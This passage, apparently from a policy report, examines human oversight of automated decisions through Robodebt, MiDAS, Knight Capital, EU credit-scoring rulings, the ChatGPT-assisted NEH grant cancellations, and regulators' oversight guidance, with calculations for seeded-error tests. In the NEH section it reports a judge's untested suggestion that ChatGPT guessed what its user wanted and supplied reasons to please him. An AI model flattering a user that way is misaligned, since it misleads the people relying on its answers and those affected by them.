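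Errors would probably be harder to prove and fix with machine learning. A Robodebt recipient could show the mistake with her payslips and a calculator, and because the same faulty step affected every averaged debt, the government could cancel them all together. A learned model may be right about most people and wrong about a few, for different reasons. One successful appeal would then reveal little about the next case, and the agency might have to decide thousands of cases again, one by one. Michigan knew the rules its software had followed, and it still needed about two years to finish reviewing its cases after it stopped the automated findings.

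Machine learning might have helped, because the usual tests on past cases could have exposed an error rate as high as MiDAS's before launch, provided the recorded outcomes of those cases were correct. If Michigan had trained a new model on its old fraud findings before the review, the model would have learned from about 44,000 false findings and might well have passed a test that treated similar false findings as correct.

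Knight's failure is the best guide to software that acts without waiting for approval. The old function on the eighth server was an ordinary programming fault. A learned model would fail in other ways, but staff would have just as little time to respond. If they discover a fault while the software is acting thousands of times a minute, they need to be able to stop it before they understand what is wrong.

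### Selection by failure

Inquiries examine systems that have already failed, so they can't show how often oversight fails. Suppose 100 government systems in one country develop a serious fault. Reviewers catch 95 of them, and the other five become scandals. In a second country, only five systems develop a serious fault, and reviewers miss all five. Each country holds five inquiries, all of which find that oversight failed, even though reviewers caught 95 per cent of the faulty systems in the first country and none in the second.

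The same problem affects conclusions about causes. Knight's staff ignored 97 emails. Unread warnings may be dangerous, but many firms whose software works well presumably also have inboxes full of automated messages that nobody reads. To find out whether unread warnings make a failure more likely, a researcher would have to count them at similar firms that didn't fail. Hindsight makes the comparison harder, because an investigator knows which message mattered, while the staff had to pick it out from the others.

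Well-documented failures are also unusually large. A fault that stops 30 people's payments is unlikely to lead to a royal commission, and they may never learn that others had the same problem. Even the large failures came to light partly because claimants went to court or to the press. A faulty system could run longer without any public record if the people it harms have no lawyer or don't know that software was involved.

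An inquiry can still show that a particular safeguard is not sufficient. Robodebt showed that an independent ombudsman can miss an unlawful rule, and Knight showed that a signed certificate does not prove that the controls work.

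## Court rulings and penalties

Unlike a commission of inquiry, which can look into anything that went wrong, a court decides only whether an organisation broke a duty that someone has sued over. But if the organisation did, the court can order it to put things right. Judges in Europe and the United States have recently ruled on a credit score, a refused phone contract and the mass cancellation of research grants.

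### A credit score that counts as the decision

When a bank buys its scores from a credit bureau, a refused applicant may find that neither company will take responsibility for the refusal. The bank may not know how the score was calculated, and the bureau, which does know, can reply that it didn't refuse her. If an underwriter signed the refusal, the bank can also say that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply because a human made the decision.

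In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit bureau involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of this gap. According to a scholarly note on the ruling, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the court held that when a bureau automatically calculates how likely someone is to meet future payments, it is itself making an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the result to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person.

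According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the dispute was over whether a SCHUFA credit score is a decision; nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, or that a refusal of credit is serious enough for Article 22. The EU court relied on the German court's account that lenders almost always refuse credit when a score is too low.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an underwriter sign the letter. If the underwriter nearly always follows the credit bureau's score, the score still counts as an automated decision by the bureau.

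Whether a score counts as a decision depends on how each lender uses it. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to each of two banks, and the first bank refuses 990 of them while the second refuses 600. The bureau used the same formula for everyone, but its score probably counts as a decision at the first bank and not at the second. Applicants can't see either figure, and the bureau may not know them unless its contracts require the banks to report them. The first bank might argue that its underwriters examined each file and would have refused the same people without a score.

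The ruling did not establish that SCHUFA had broken the law. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exception to Article 22 covered credit scoring.

### What a credit-rating company must explain

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*. The customer wanted to know how the company had reached its result and relied on the right in Article 15 of the GDPR to meaningful information about the logic involved.

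An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken this duty, or had at least failed to give sufficient reasons for withholding the information. The decision was final, but the customer still didn't get an explanation. *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the authorities refused to enforce the decision, saying the company had already done enough. The customer went back to court, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked the EU court what the company had to do in practice.

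According to its press release on *Case C‑203/22* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union requires a company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the person who asked can understand. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025* summarises the ruling as requiring this explanation instead of disclosure of the algorithm.

Suppose the bank with the simple scorecard described earlier receives such a request. If it replied that it considers "income, debts and credit history", it would be describing its general policy but not what it did with the applicant's data. It could send a printout of the code, which contains the whole procedure, but few applicants could read it. The bank would seem to come much closer to the standard if it listed the figures it used for her, explained how they affected her score and told her that a debt ratio of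 25 per cent would have been enough.

The word "actually" also seems to rule out a plausible reason generated by a language model if the company can't connect that reason to its real procedure. But the phrase "procedure and principles" doesn't settle which baseline a bank should use when it names a main reason.

### Trade secrets in court

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its calculation method and exact data sources were trade secrets. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes an Austrian provision that supported the company. Under it, people generally have no right of access to information that would endanger a business or trade secret of the company holding it or of a third party. The article concludes that this provision conflicts with EU law.

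Under the EU ruling, a company can't withhold information just by claiming it is a trade secret. A court or data-protection authority has to examine the disputed material in private and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The outcome may therefore differ for each piece of information. A company has a much weaker case for withholding the income figure it used, which is the customer's own data, than the weights in its formula.

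This arrangement prevents a company from deciding for itself whether its claim to secrecy is valid. But it depends on a judge who can understand the material, and the customer can't point out mistakes in documents that only the judge has seen. If the file records a missed payment that never happened, a judge reading it alone would have no reason to doubt it.

### ChatGPT and the cancelled grants

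In early April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research and public projects in subjects such as history and literature. Judge McMahon (2026) ruled on 7 May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, that the cancellations were unlawful.

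NEH staff first rated Biden-era grants by how much they involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects the new administration opposed. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up to cut spending, then took over. One of them, Justin Fox, looked for more grants to cancel among those staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for an answer of under 120 characters that began with yes or no.

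Fox didn't define DEI for ChatGPT and didn't know how it interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read the grant applications. ChatGPT linked DEI to applications for a whaling museum that planned an "inclusive" exhibition, a museum of decorative metalwork, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and a project to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into the spreadsheets he used to choose which grants to cancel. McMahon found that the government had cancelled 1,057 grants solely because this process linked them to DEI.

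Two people could have caught the mistakes. Fox had the power to reject ChatGPT's answers, but the government couldn't name any case in which he had disagreed with one and kept the grant. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, knew the subject much better than Fox did. During the review, he didn't know that the reasons came from ChatGPT, but he asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason showed no link to DEI. He conceded in the same email that "it's your decision", and DOGE rejected his request. When lawyers later showed him some of the reasons, he agreed that several made no sense.

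DOGE wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency. The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, still describes McDonald as the person who cancelled the grants. But when lawyers questioned him under oath, he couldn't explain why some grants survived while similar ones didn't. McMahon concluded that someone who can't explain such choices isn't exercising meaningful authority over them. An inspector could ask a caseworker the same questions about his own files, although even an honest caseworker may forget his reasons after a year.

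### The constitutional holdings and the remarks on AI

McMahon decided the case on three grounds:

- **Authority:** Congress gave control of these grants to the agency's chairperson and gave DOGE none, so DOGE had no power to cancel them.
- **Free speech:** the government cancelled grants because it associated them with a viewpoint it disliked or with the previous administration.
- **Equal protection:** it used race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel.

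None of these rulings depends on a rule about AI. Even if Fox had read all the applications himself, he would have lacked the authority to cancel the grants. The free-speech ruling also rests on the staff ratings and on a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants". The equal-protection ruling relies more heavily on ChatGPT's answers, but Fox had also searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". He testified that he agreed with ChatGPT's answer that a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI, because it focused on "a singular race".

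ChatGPT gave different answers for two similar grants, both involving discussions about veterans. It answered yes for the one about Chinese American veterans and no for the one involving veterans in West Texas, explaining that the second "focuses on veterans".

In her most important passage on AI, McMahon rejected the government's suggestion that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. She replied that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they become its own for constitutional purposes. She had to answer this defence because it would otherwise have weakened two of the three grounds. This was easy to do because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and used the answers, but the same reasoning would probably apply to an agency that adopts a supplier's score.

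Her other remarks on AI carry less weight. She suggested that ChatGPT may have guessed what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and the wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers. Almost any humanities project relates to diversity or inclusion "at all" if the reader takes those words broadly enough. The result of the case didn't depend on which explanation was right.

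McMahon did not decide the claim most closely related to human oversight. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's action as arbitrary if the agency didn't examine the relevant facts or satisfactorily explain its decision. But the Supreme Court's emergency orders in 2025 had cast doubt on whether district courts could hear such claims about cancelled grants. Since the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds, she chose to wait for a fuller ruling.

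This limits how much the case can help a benefit claimant. Suppose an agency's caseworkers have full legal authority but approve every score without reading the file. If the scores don't discriminate or punish anyone's opinions, none of McMahon's three grounds would help the claimant. She would have to convince a court that approving scores without reading the file is arbitrary or denies her a fair procedure. McMahon is also a trial-court judge, so other judges don't have to follow her ruling and a higher court can overturn it.

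### What each remedy changes

The law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) reports that McMahon ordered the agency to reinstate the grants and barred the government from spending the money elsewhere. In a statement with two other plaintiffs, the American Historical Association (2026) quoted her declaration that the cancellations were "without legal effect". Annulment of this kind gives people back what they lost, whereas the remedies in other cases did different things:

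| Remedy | Case | What the affected person gets | What it leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annulment | NEH grants | The grant again | How the agency will review grants in future |
| Disclosure | Dun & Bradstreet | An explanation of the credit assessment | The refusal itself |
| Compensation | Michigan's MiDAS | About $6,700 on average, before any fees | Homes already lost |
| Fine and outside consultant | Knight Capital | Nothing directly | Losses of other investors |

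Disclosure can make a stronger remedy possible, although it looks like the weakest of these remedies because the customer still has no phone contract. If the explanation shows that the company used the wrong address or someone else's debt, the customer can have the data corrected and apply again. Even if it shows no mistake, the customer learns what would have to change.

A fine doesn't compensate the person harmed, so its value depends on whether it changes what organisations do. Knight Capital's penalty was less than 3 per cent of what its faulty software had already cost it, so the firm was unlikely to learn much more from the fine. Penalties matter more when an organisation's mistakes mostly harm other people, as when a lender wrongly refuses a few hundred applicants and loses only the small profit on their loans. Knight also had to hire a consultant, who could look for other faults before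 they caused harm.

Annulment can also come too late. The historian Benjamin Holtzman had a grant that barred him from teaching while he wrote a book, and the grant period ended in August 2025, more than eight months before the judgment. McMahon had frozen the money earlier, so it was still available, but the year had already passed. She also warned that grantees might need a separate lawsuit in another court to get an order for payment.

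### Who can sue and what they need to know

American federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury. The grantees qualified because they had lost money, and their professional associations could sue on behalf of members. McMahon had earlier dismissed the parts of the case about staff cuts and closed programmes at the agency. Because of the injury requirement, a journalist who finds a badly run system in a public inventory can write about it but usually can't sue.

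An injured person also has to know enough to start a case. The letter telling the grantees they had lost their money cited the agency's priorities and the president's agenda, but did not mention ChatGPT or DEI. When the grantees sued in May 2025, they did not know how DOGE had chosen which grants to cut.

The government at first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision, none of which disclosed the use of AI. McMahon found the record incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and the plaintiffs questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath. The plaintiffs later added the claim of racial and other discrimination, which became one of the three grounds on which they won. Some of the plaintiffs accused the three men of failing to keep messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. McMahon refused to impose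 sanctions because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that any loss had harmed their case or that anyone had meant to keep evidence from them.

The grantees belonged to organisations that could pay for a lawsuit, and more than 1,400 recipients had lost their grants in the same few days. Few people who receive an automated refusal have these advantages. A refused loan applicant doesn't know who else the bank refused. The Austrian phone contract was worth €120 a year, which might not pay for an hour of a specialist lawyer's time.

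Even small obstacles greatly reduce the number of lawsuits when people must overcome several of them. Suppose software wrongly refuses 10,000 people. One in ten learns that software was involved, one in ten of those asks for an explanation, one in ten of those complains about the answer, and one in ten of those goes to court, which leaves one lawsuit. If better notices and cheaper legal help doubled each of the four shares, there would be 16.

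A rise in lawsuits may mean that people have become better informed. A country with no cases may have excellent oversight, or it may have people who never learn that they have a claim. Organisations can also settle the cases they expect to lose, which leaves no ruling to count.

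## Oversight requirements that an inspector can test

A data-protection authority can examine how an organisation reviews its software's outputs without waiting for an injured person to sue. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, did this with the tax administration, the Belastingdienst, which uses software to select people and small businesses for checks. It asked for a plan, due by 1 December 2025, for testing whether those tools comply with the law. According to the Belastingdienst's response, one of the authority's concerns was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration had not yet been able to demonstrate that it did.

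Without records, an inspector can't distinguish an organisation that reviews AI outputs well from one that doesn't review them at all. A duty of "meaningful oversight" is therefore hard to enforce unless it also specifies what evidence the organisation must keep.

### European and Dutch guidance

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has come closest to listing that evidence. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues that organisations assume too much about reviewers, for example that they will know when to step in. It proposes that an organisation presume a system is automated if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. The organisation would then, in effect, have to show that its reviewers affect decisions. But the paper disclaims any legal interpretation, and it ends by calling for standard measures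 of oversight that don't yet exist.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* followed in May 2026. EU institutions can use its tick boxes to assess their own systems, including those that only make recommendations. The topics include workload limits, override records and planted errors. The EDPS states that the list is "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool", so an institution's answers don't establish whether it has complied with the law.

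The Dutch authority chose open questions instead. Its consultation draft of March 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), deals mainly with whether a review is good enough to take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. It suggests asking how many decisions a reviewer makes each day and whether there is a daily minimum, but sets no ideal time per case. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), several respondents asked about the draft's legal status, and others warned against making individual reviewers responsible for errors that result from wider choices.

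The final version appeared in July 2025, and descriptions of it differ. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), a press release from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, presents it as practical help for organisations. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes it as requiring manageable workloads, real authority to override, and monitoring that includes override rates. The press release is probably the better guide to the guidance's legal force, because the authority would presumably have to show a breach of the GDPR itself to penalise a company. The guidance would help explain what "meaningful" means.

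Privacy regulators from around the world took a similar approach in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), on which the US Federal Trade Commission abstained. The resolution, the Dutch draft and the EDPS checklist all suggest planting wrong outputs to see whether reviewers notice, but none specifies how many a reviewer has to catch.

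### Seven measures and their empty versions

An organisation can satisfy almost any of these measures on paper without improving its review. For each measure, the table lists what an inspector could examine and how an organisation might comply only on paper.

| Measure | What an inspector can examine | Empty compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Workload limit | Timed reviews of sample files, compared with the daily quota | Setting the "maximum" at the current caseload |
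| Override and error-detection figures | Blind second decisions on both overridden and accepted cases | Setting a target, which staff meet by changing trivial details |
| Decision logs | Which documents the reviewer opened, and when | Filling the reason field with a stock phrase |
| Independent second review | Whether the second reviewer could see the first decision | A second signature |
| Seeded errors | The planted cases, who knew about them, and every result | Planting obvious errors, or warning staff |
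| Decisions without the system | Accuracy on unaided cases over time | Choosing easy files, or leaving the score visible |
| Power to stop the system | A timed drill | Giving the power to a committee that meets monthly |

The workload limit is probably the easiest to enforce. The Dutch draft suggests running through the process several times with reviewers to estimate how long a decision takes, using invented data if necessary. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer with a quota of 240 files a day would need 40 hours to meet it, so an inspector can show that the quota is too high without knowing whether any particular decision was wrong.

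Override figures are harder to use. In its draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats them as a starting point for further investigation, which seems right. According to the EDPS, an institution shouldn't put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. So a high override rate may be a sign of bad software, and no target rate would be right for every system.

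Logging rules can also discourage good review. The Global Privacy Assembly wants reviewers to document their decisions, particularly when they reject the system's output. This helps the organisation find recurring faults, but if only rejections need a written reason, accepting the output becomes easier, as it was in the Polish job centres. An agency could also require reasons for a random sample of acceptances. Respondents to the Dutch consultation suggested letting reviewers record disagreement with the algorithm. Reviewers who lack the evidence to override an output could then still record their doubts.

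The Dutch draft suggests regularly giving staff cases without the algorithm to test whether they can still decide unaided. It also suggests mixing in people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't assume every file is suspicious. This might also reveal cases that the algorithm misses. The drawback is that a randomly chosen person may have to answer questions, and the draft acknowledges that even a request for information can be a negative experience.

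The power to stop the system also depends on staff being able to work without it. The EDPS checklist includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets a reviewer halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. But if halting the software also halts every benefit payment, hardly anyone will dare to use that authority. An inspector should therefore ask for a drill in which staff stop the system and process the day's claims by hand.

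### Two reviewers and the rule for disagreements

For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which two people check each case. The second person can see the first one's decision (a sequential check), or the two can decide without seeing each other's decisions (a parallel check), which the EDPS notes limits the influence of the first judgement. Its checklist also includes a documented procedure for resolving disagreements.

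That procedure can determine whether the second reviewer helps at all. Take the earlier example of 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong. Each reviewer corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones and overturns 3 per cent of the right ones, and the two make their mistakes independently:

| Rule | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overturned | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 3% | 585 |
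| Two reviewers, either can override | 64% | 5.9% | 741 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 16% | 0.09% | 429 |

The software alone makes 500 errors, so only the last rule improves on it with these reviewers. If each reviewer overturned only 0.5 per cent of the right outputs, the order would reverse, with 275 errors when either can override and 420 when both must agree. Real reviewers tend to find the same cases difficult, so adding a second would probably change the totals less than this. An agency can't choose the better rule until it has measured both rates.

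### How many seeded errors to plant

Suppose an agency wants to show that a reviewer catches more than 80 per cent of wrong outputs. If his true rate were exactly 80 per cent, the chance that he would catch all of n seeded errors is

0.8ⁿ

A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors has a 5.5 per cent chance of catching all of 13 seeded errors and a 4.4 per cent chance of catching all of 14. A perfect score on 14 therefore supports a detection rate above 80 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because a reviewer at or below that rate would catch all 14 less than one time in 20.

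If the test allows one miss, the calculation has to include every way of missing exactly one seed. With 22 seeds, the chance of catching at least 21 is

0.8²² + 22 × 0.2 × 0.8²¹ = 4.8 per cent

With 21 seeds it would be 5.8 per cent, so 21 out of 22 is the smallest passing score with one miss. But these short tests are hard even for good reviewers:

| Seeds | Needed to pass | Chance that a reviewer who catches 90% passes |
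|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 23% |
| 22 | 21 | 34% |
| 30 | 28 | 41% |
| 100 | 87 | 88% |

A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten would fail the shortest test, which has 14 seeds, about three times out of four. A failure therefore shows only that the agency hasn't yet established that the reviewer is good enough, and disciplining the reviewer for it would be unfair. The agency also has to fix the number of seeds in advance and report every attempt, because a reviewer with a true rate of 80 per cent who took the 14-seed test ten times would have a 36 per cent chance of passing at least once.

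An agency could reach 100 seeds sooner by giving five to each of 20 reviewers, but the result would measure the office as a whole, not any one reviewer. The office would pass with 87 seeds caught even if two reviewers caught none of their combined ten and the other 18 caught 87 of their 90.

Seeded errors also can't reveal whether a reviewer rejects too much. A reviewer who overturned every recommendation would score 14 out of 14. If 5 per cent of outputs are wrong and he catches 80 per cent of those errors, he reduces the total number of errors only if he overturns fewer than about 4.2 per cent of the correct outputs. To show with the same confidence that he does, the agency would need to test him on at least 70 outputs it knows to be correct, and he would have to accept all of them.

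Bainbridge's objection, that operators would stop trusting a computer made to fail more often, matters less when the software already makes many mistakes. If 5 per cent of real outputs are wrong and one file in 200 is a seed, the error rate the reviewer sees rises only to about 5.5 per cent. But if the software is wrong once in 200 files, the same share of seeds doubles the error rate. The agency would then have to plant seeds more rarely and wait longer for a result. At one seed in 1,000 files and 240 files a day, 14 seeds would take about 58 working days.

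### Seeds that resemble real errors

These calculations assume that a seed is as hard to notice as a real error. Suppose 70 per cent of the software's real errors come from outdated income figures, and the rest from impossible dates of birth. A caseworker notices every impossible date but only 30 per cent of the outdated income figures, so he catches 51 per cent of real errors. If the agency plants only impossible dates, he will catch all 14 seeds.

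The agency can copy real errors from decisions that tribunals overturned. But claimants appeal only the mistakes they notice, so the agency also needs errors from a random sample of cases that a second team has decided again. To support the same detection rate for each of five kinds of error, it needs at least 70 planted errors. One reason to keep re-deciding real cases as well is that the agency cannot plant a kind of error that nobody has discovered yet.

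Planted files also create a practical problem, because a good caseworker may phone the claimant and an invented claimant can't answer. The agency could instead take a closed claim, replace the income figure with an old one and leave the correct payslip in the file. This tests whether the caseworker reads the documents, but not whether they would ask the right question on the phone. Someone must also remove the planted file before it affects a payment. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies only where this won't harm individuals or operators' performance.

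Reviewers may resent the test. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns in its draft that monitoring can make them less willing to question an algorithm openly, and says organisations can help prevent this through how they communicate the monitoring. The Global Privacy Assembly would judge reviewers on whether they did the task diligently, not on how the decision turned out. By that standard, a caseworker who opened the payslip and misread it did better than one who never opened it, although both missed the error.

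### False threats in airport baggage

Airports already plant errors of this kind. Threat image projection software inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images of bags at unpredictable intervals. Screeners must respond, and they learn immediately whether they found or missed the threat. The EDPS recommends the technique to keep people attentive. Its account shows that such tests are practical during normal work, but it gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how much the tests improve performance.

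The test suits baggage screening unusually well. Everything the screener needs is in the image, and the right answer is known because the software inserted the threat. Real bombs are also so rare that an airport could hardly use them to measure detection. A benefits agency has plenty of real errors to study, but the right answer may depend on a document that isn't in the file. A lender may never learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

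The two tests also measure different things. A screener has to notice a planted weapon in an image, while a caseworker given a seeded error has to contradict a recommendation, perhaps knowing that he will have to justify himself. Good results from airports would therefore be weak evidence that caseworkers resist automation bias.

The airport system gives instant feedback, so it trains people as well as testing them. The EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. An agency that gives feedback after each seed may benefit in the same way, but it has to keep creating new seeds. Otherwise its reviewers may learn to recognise the seeds without getting better at finding real errors.

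### Proof before deployment

The measures described so far test a system after it has started to affect people. Under Green's proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, an agency would have to present written evidence and then get public approval before deploying a system. The evidence would have to show that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that the planned oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is untrustworthy or is poorly suited to the decision, the agency shouldn't use it even with a human reviewer. The EDPS analysis also supports public evaluation and approval before deployment.

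An agency could produce the evidence with a trial on closed claims. One group of caseworkers would decide without the software and another with it, and the agency would compare both with the software alone. The correct decision on each claim would need to be reliably known, and the caseworkers would need their normal workload. If they had an hour per file in the trial but two minutes on the job, the results would be weak evidence of how well they decide on the job.

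Neither stage of Green's proposal can replace the other. A trial is needed to establish whether reviewers catch errors, but however accurate the software is, the public still has to decide matters such as whether a town wants software to select benefit claimants for investigation at all.

Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), starts from an idea in democratic theory. People can trust an institution more if its design assumes that the people in it may fail or act in their own interest. The EDPS summarises his six principles:

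- **Justification:** organisations explain in detail why they need the system and what they expect from it.
- **Periodic mandates:** auditors and review panels serve limited terms or rotate.
- **Collective decisions:** several people or bodies take part in oversight.
- **Limited competence:** each overseer has a narrowly defined task.
- **Justiciability:** people can challenge both public and private organisations in court.
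- **Transparency:** organisations disclose how oversight works and publish the results of tests.

An inspector could check most of these from documents, such as the date when an auditor's term ends. Publishing test results would probably add the most, because the inventories that agencies publish now don't show how many errors reviewers miss. Rotating auditors helps prevent gaming, since an auditor who has used the same seeds for years may have grown comfortable with the people he tests. The EDPS cites a study suggesting that the approach may fail where an organisation's own norms are biased, because adding people with the same bias doesn't remove it. Laux offers a framework for trustworthy local arrangements and doesn't claim that it guarantees safe systems.

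### Cost, delay and the errors of unaided officials

The cost of testing varies widely with the size of the sample. The EDPS checklist gives sampling 10 per cent of decision logs as an example. In an office where 20 caseworkers each handle 240 files a day, that would be 480 files a day. Deciding them again at ten minutes each would take 80 hours, or ten full-time auditors. Few agencies would pay for that, and one that had to meet the percentage would probably only glance at each file. A 1 per cent sample needs one auditor and yields 960 properly checked cases in a month of 20 working days, which is a much better use of the money than a superficial check of 9,600.

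Delay can also harm people. If an agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and its officials get 8 per cent wrong without software and 5.85 per cent wrong with it, a year's wait for approval results in 2,150 extra errors. But if the software is like Michigan's MiDAS, the same delay could prevent thousands of false accusations. The agency can't know which is true until it has run the trial on closed claims, which it could do early because the trial might take only weeks. When a supplier releases a minor update, the agency could repeat the trial without repeating the public approval.

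The hardest objection is that rejecting the software would leave more errors in place than using it with flawed oversight. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. On the figures above, officials alone would make 800 errors in 10,000 claims, officials with the software 585, and the software alone 500. The software improves officials' decisions, as Green requires, but the oversight fails his other test because the reviewers add more errors than they remove. Removing the reviewers would produce the fewest errors, but it would also create the fully automated decisions that Article 22 restricts, and nobody would be left to respond to a claimant whose circumstances don't fit the rules.

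A trial would at least show the agency which part to repair. In the earlier calculation, requiring two reviewers to agree on each override reduced the total to 429 errors, fewer than the software makes alone. Using two reviewers would double the cost of review, and the agency would have to decide whether avoiding 156 errors in every 10,000 claims is worth the money.
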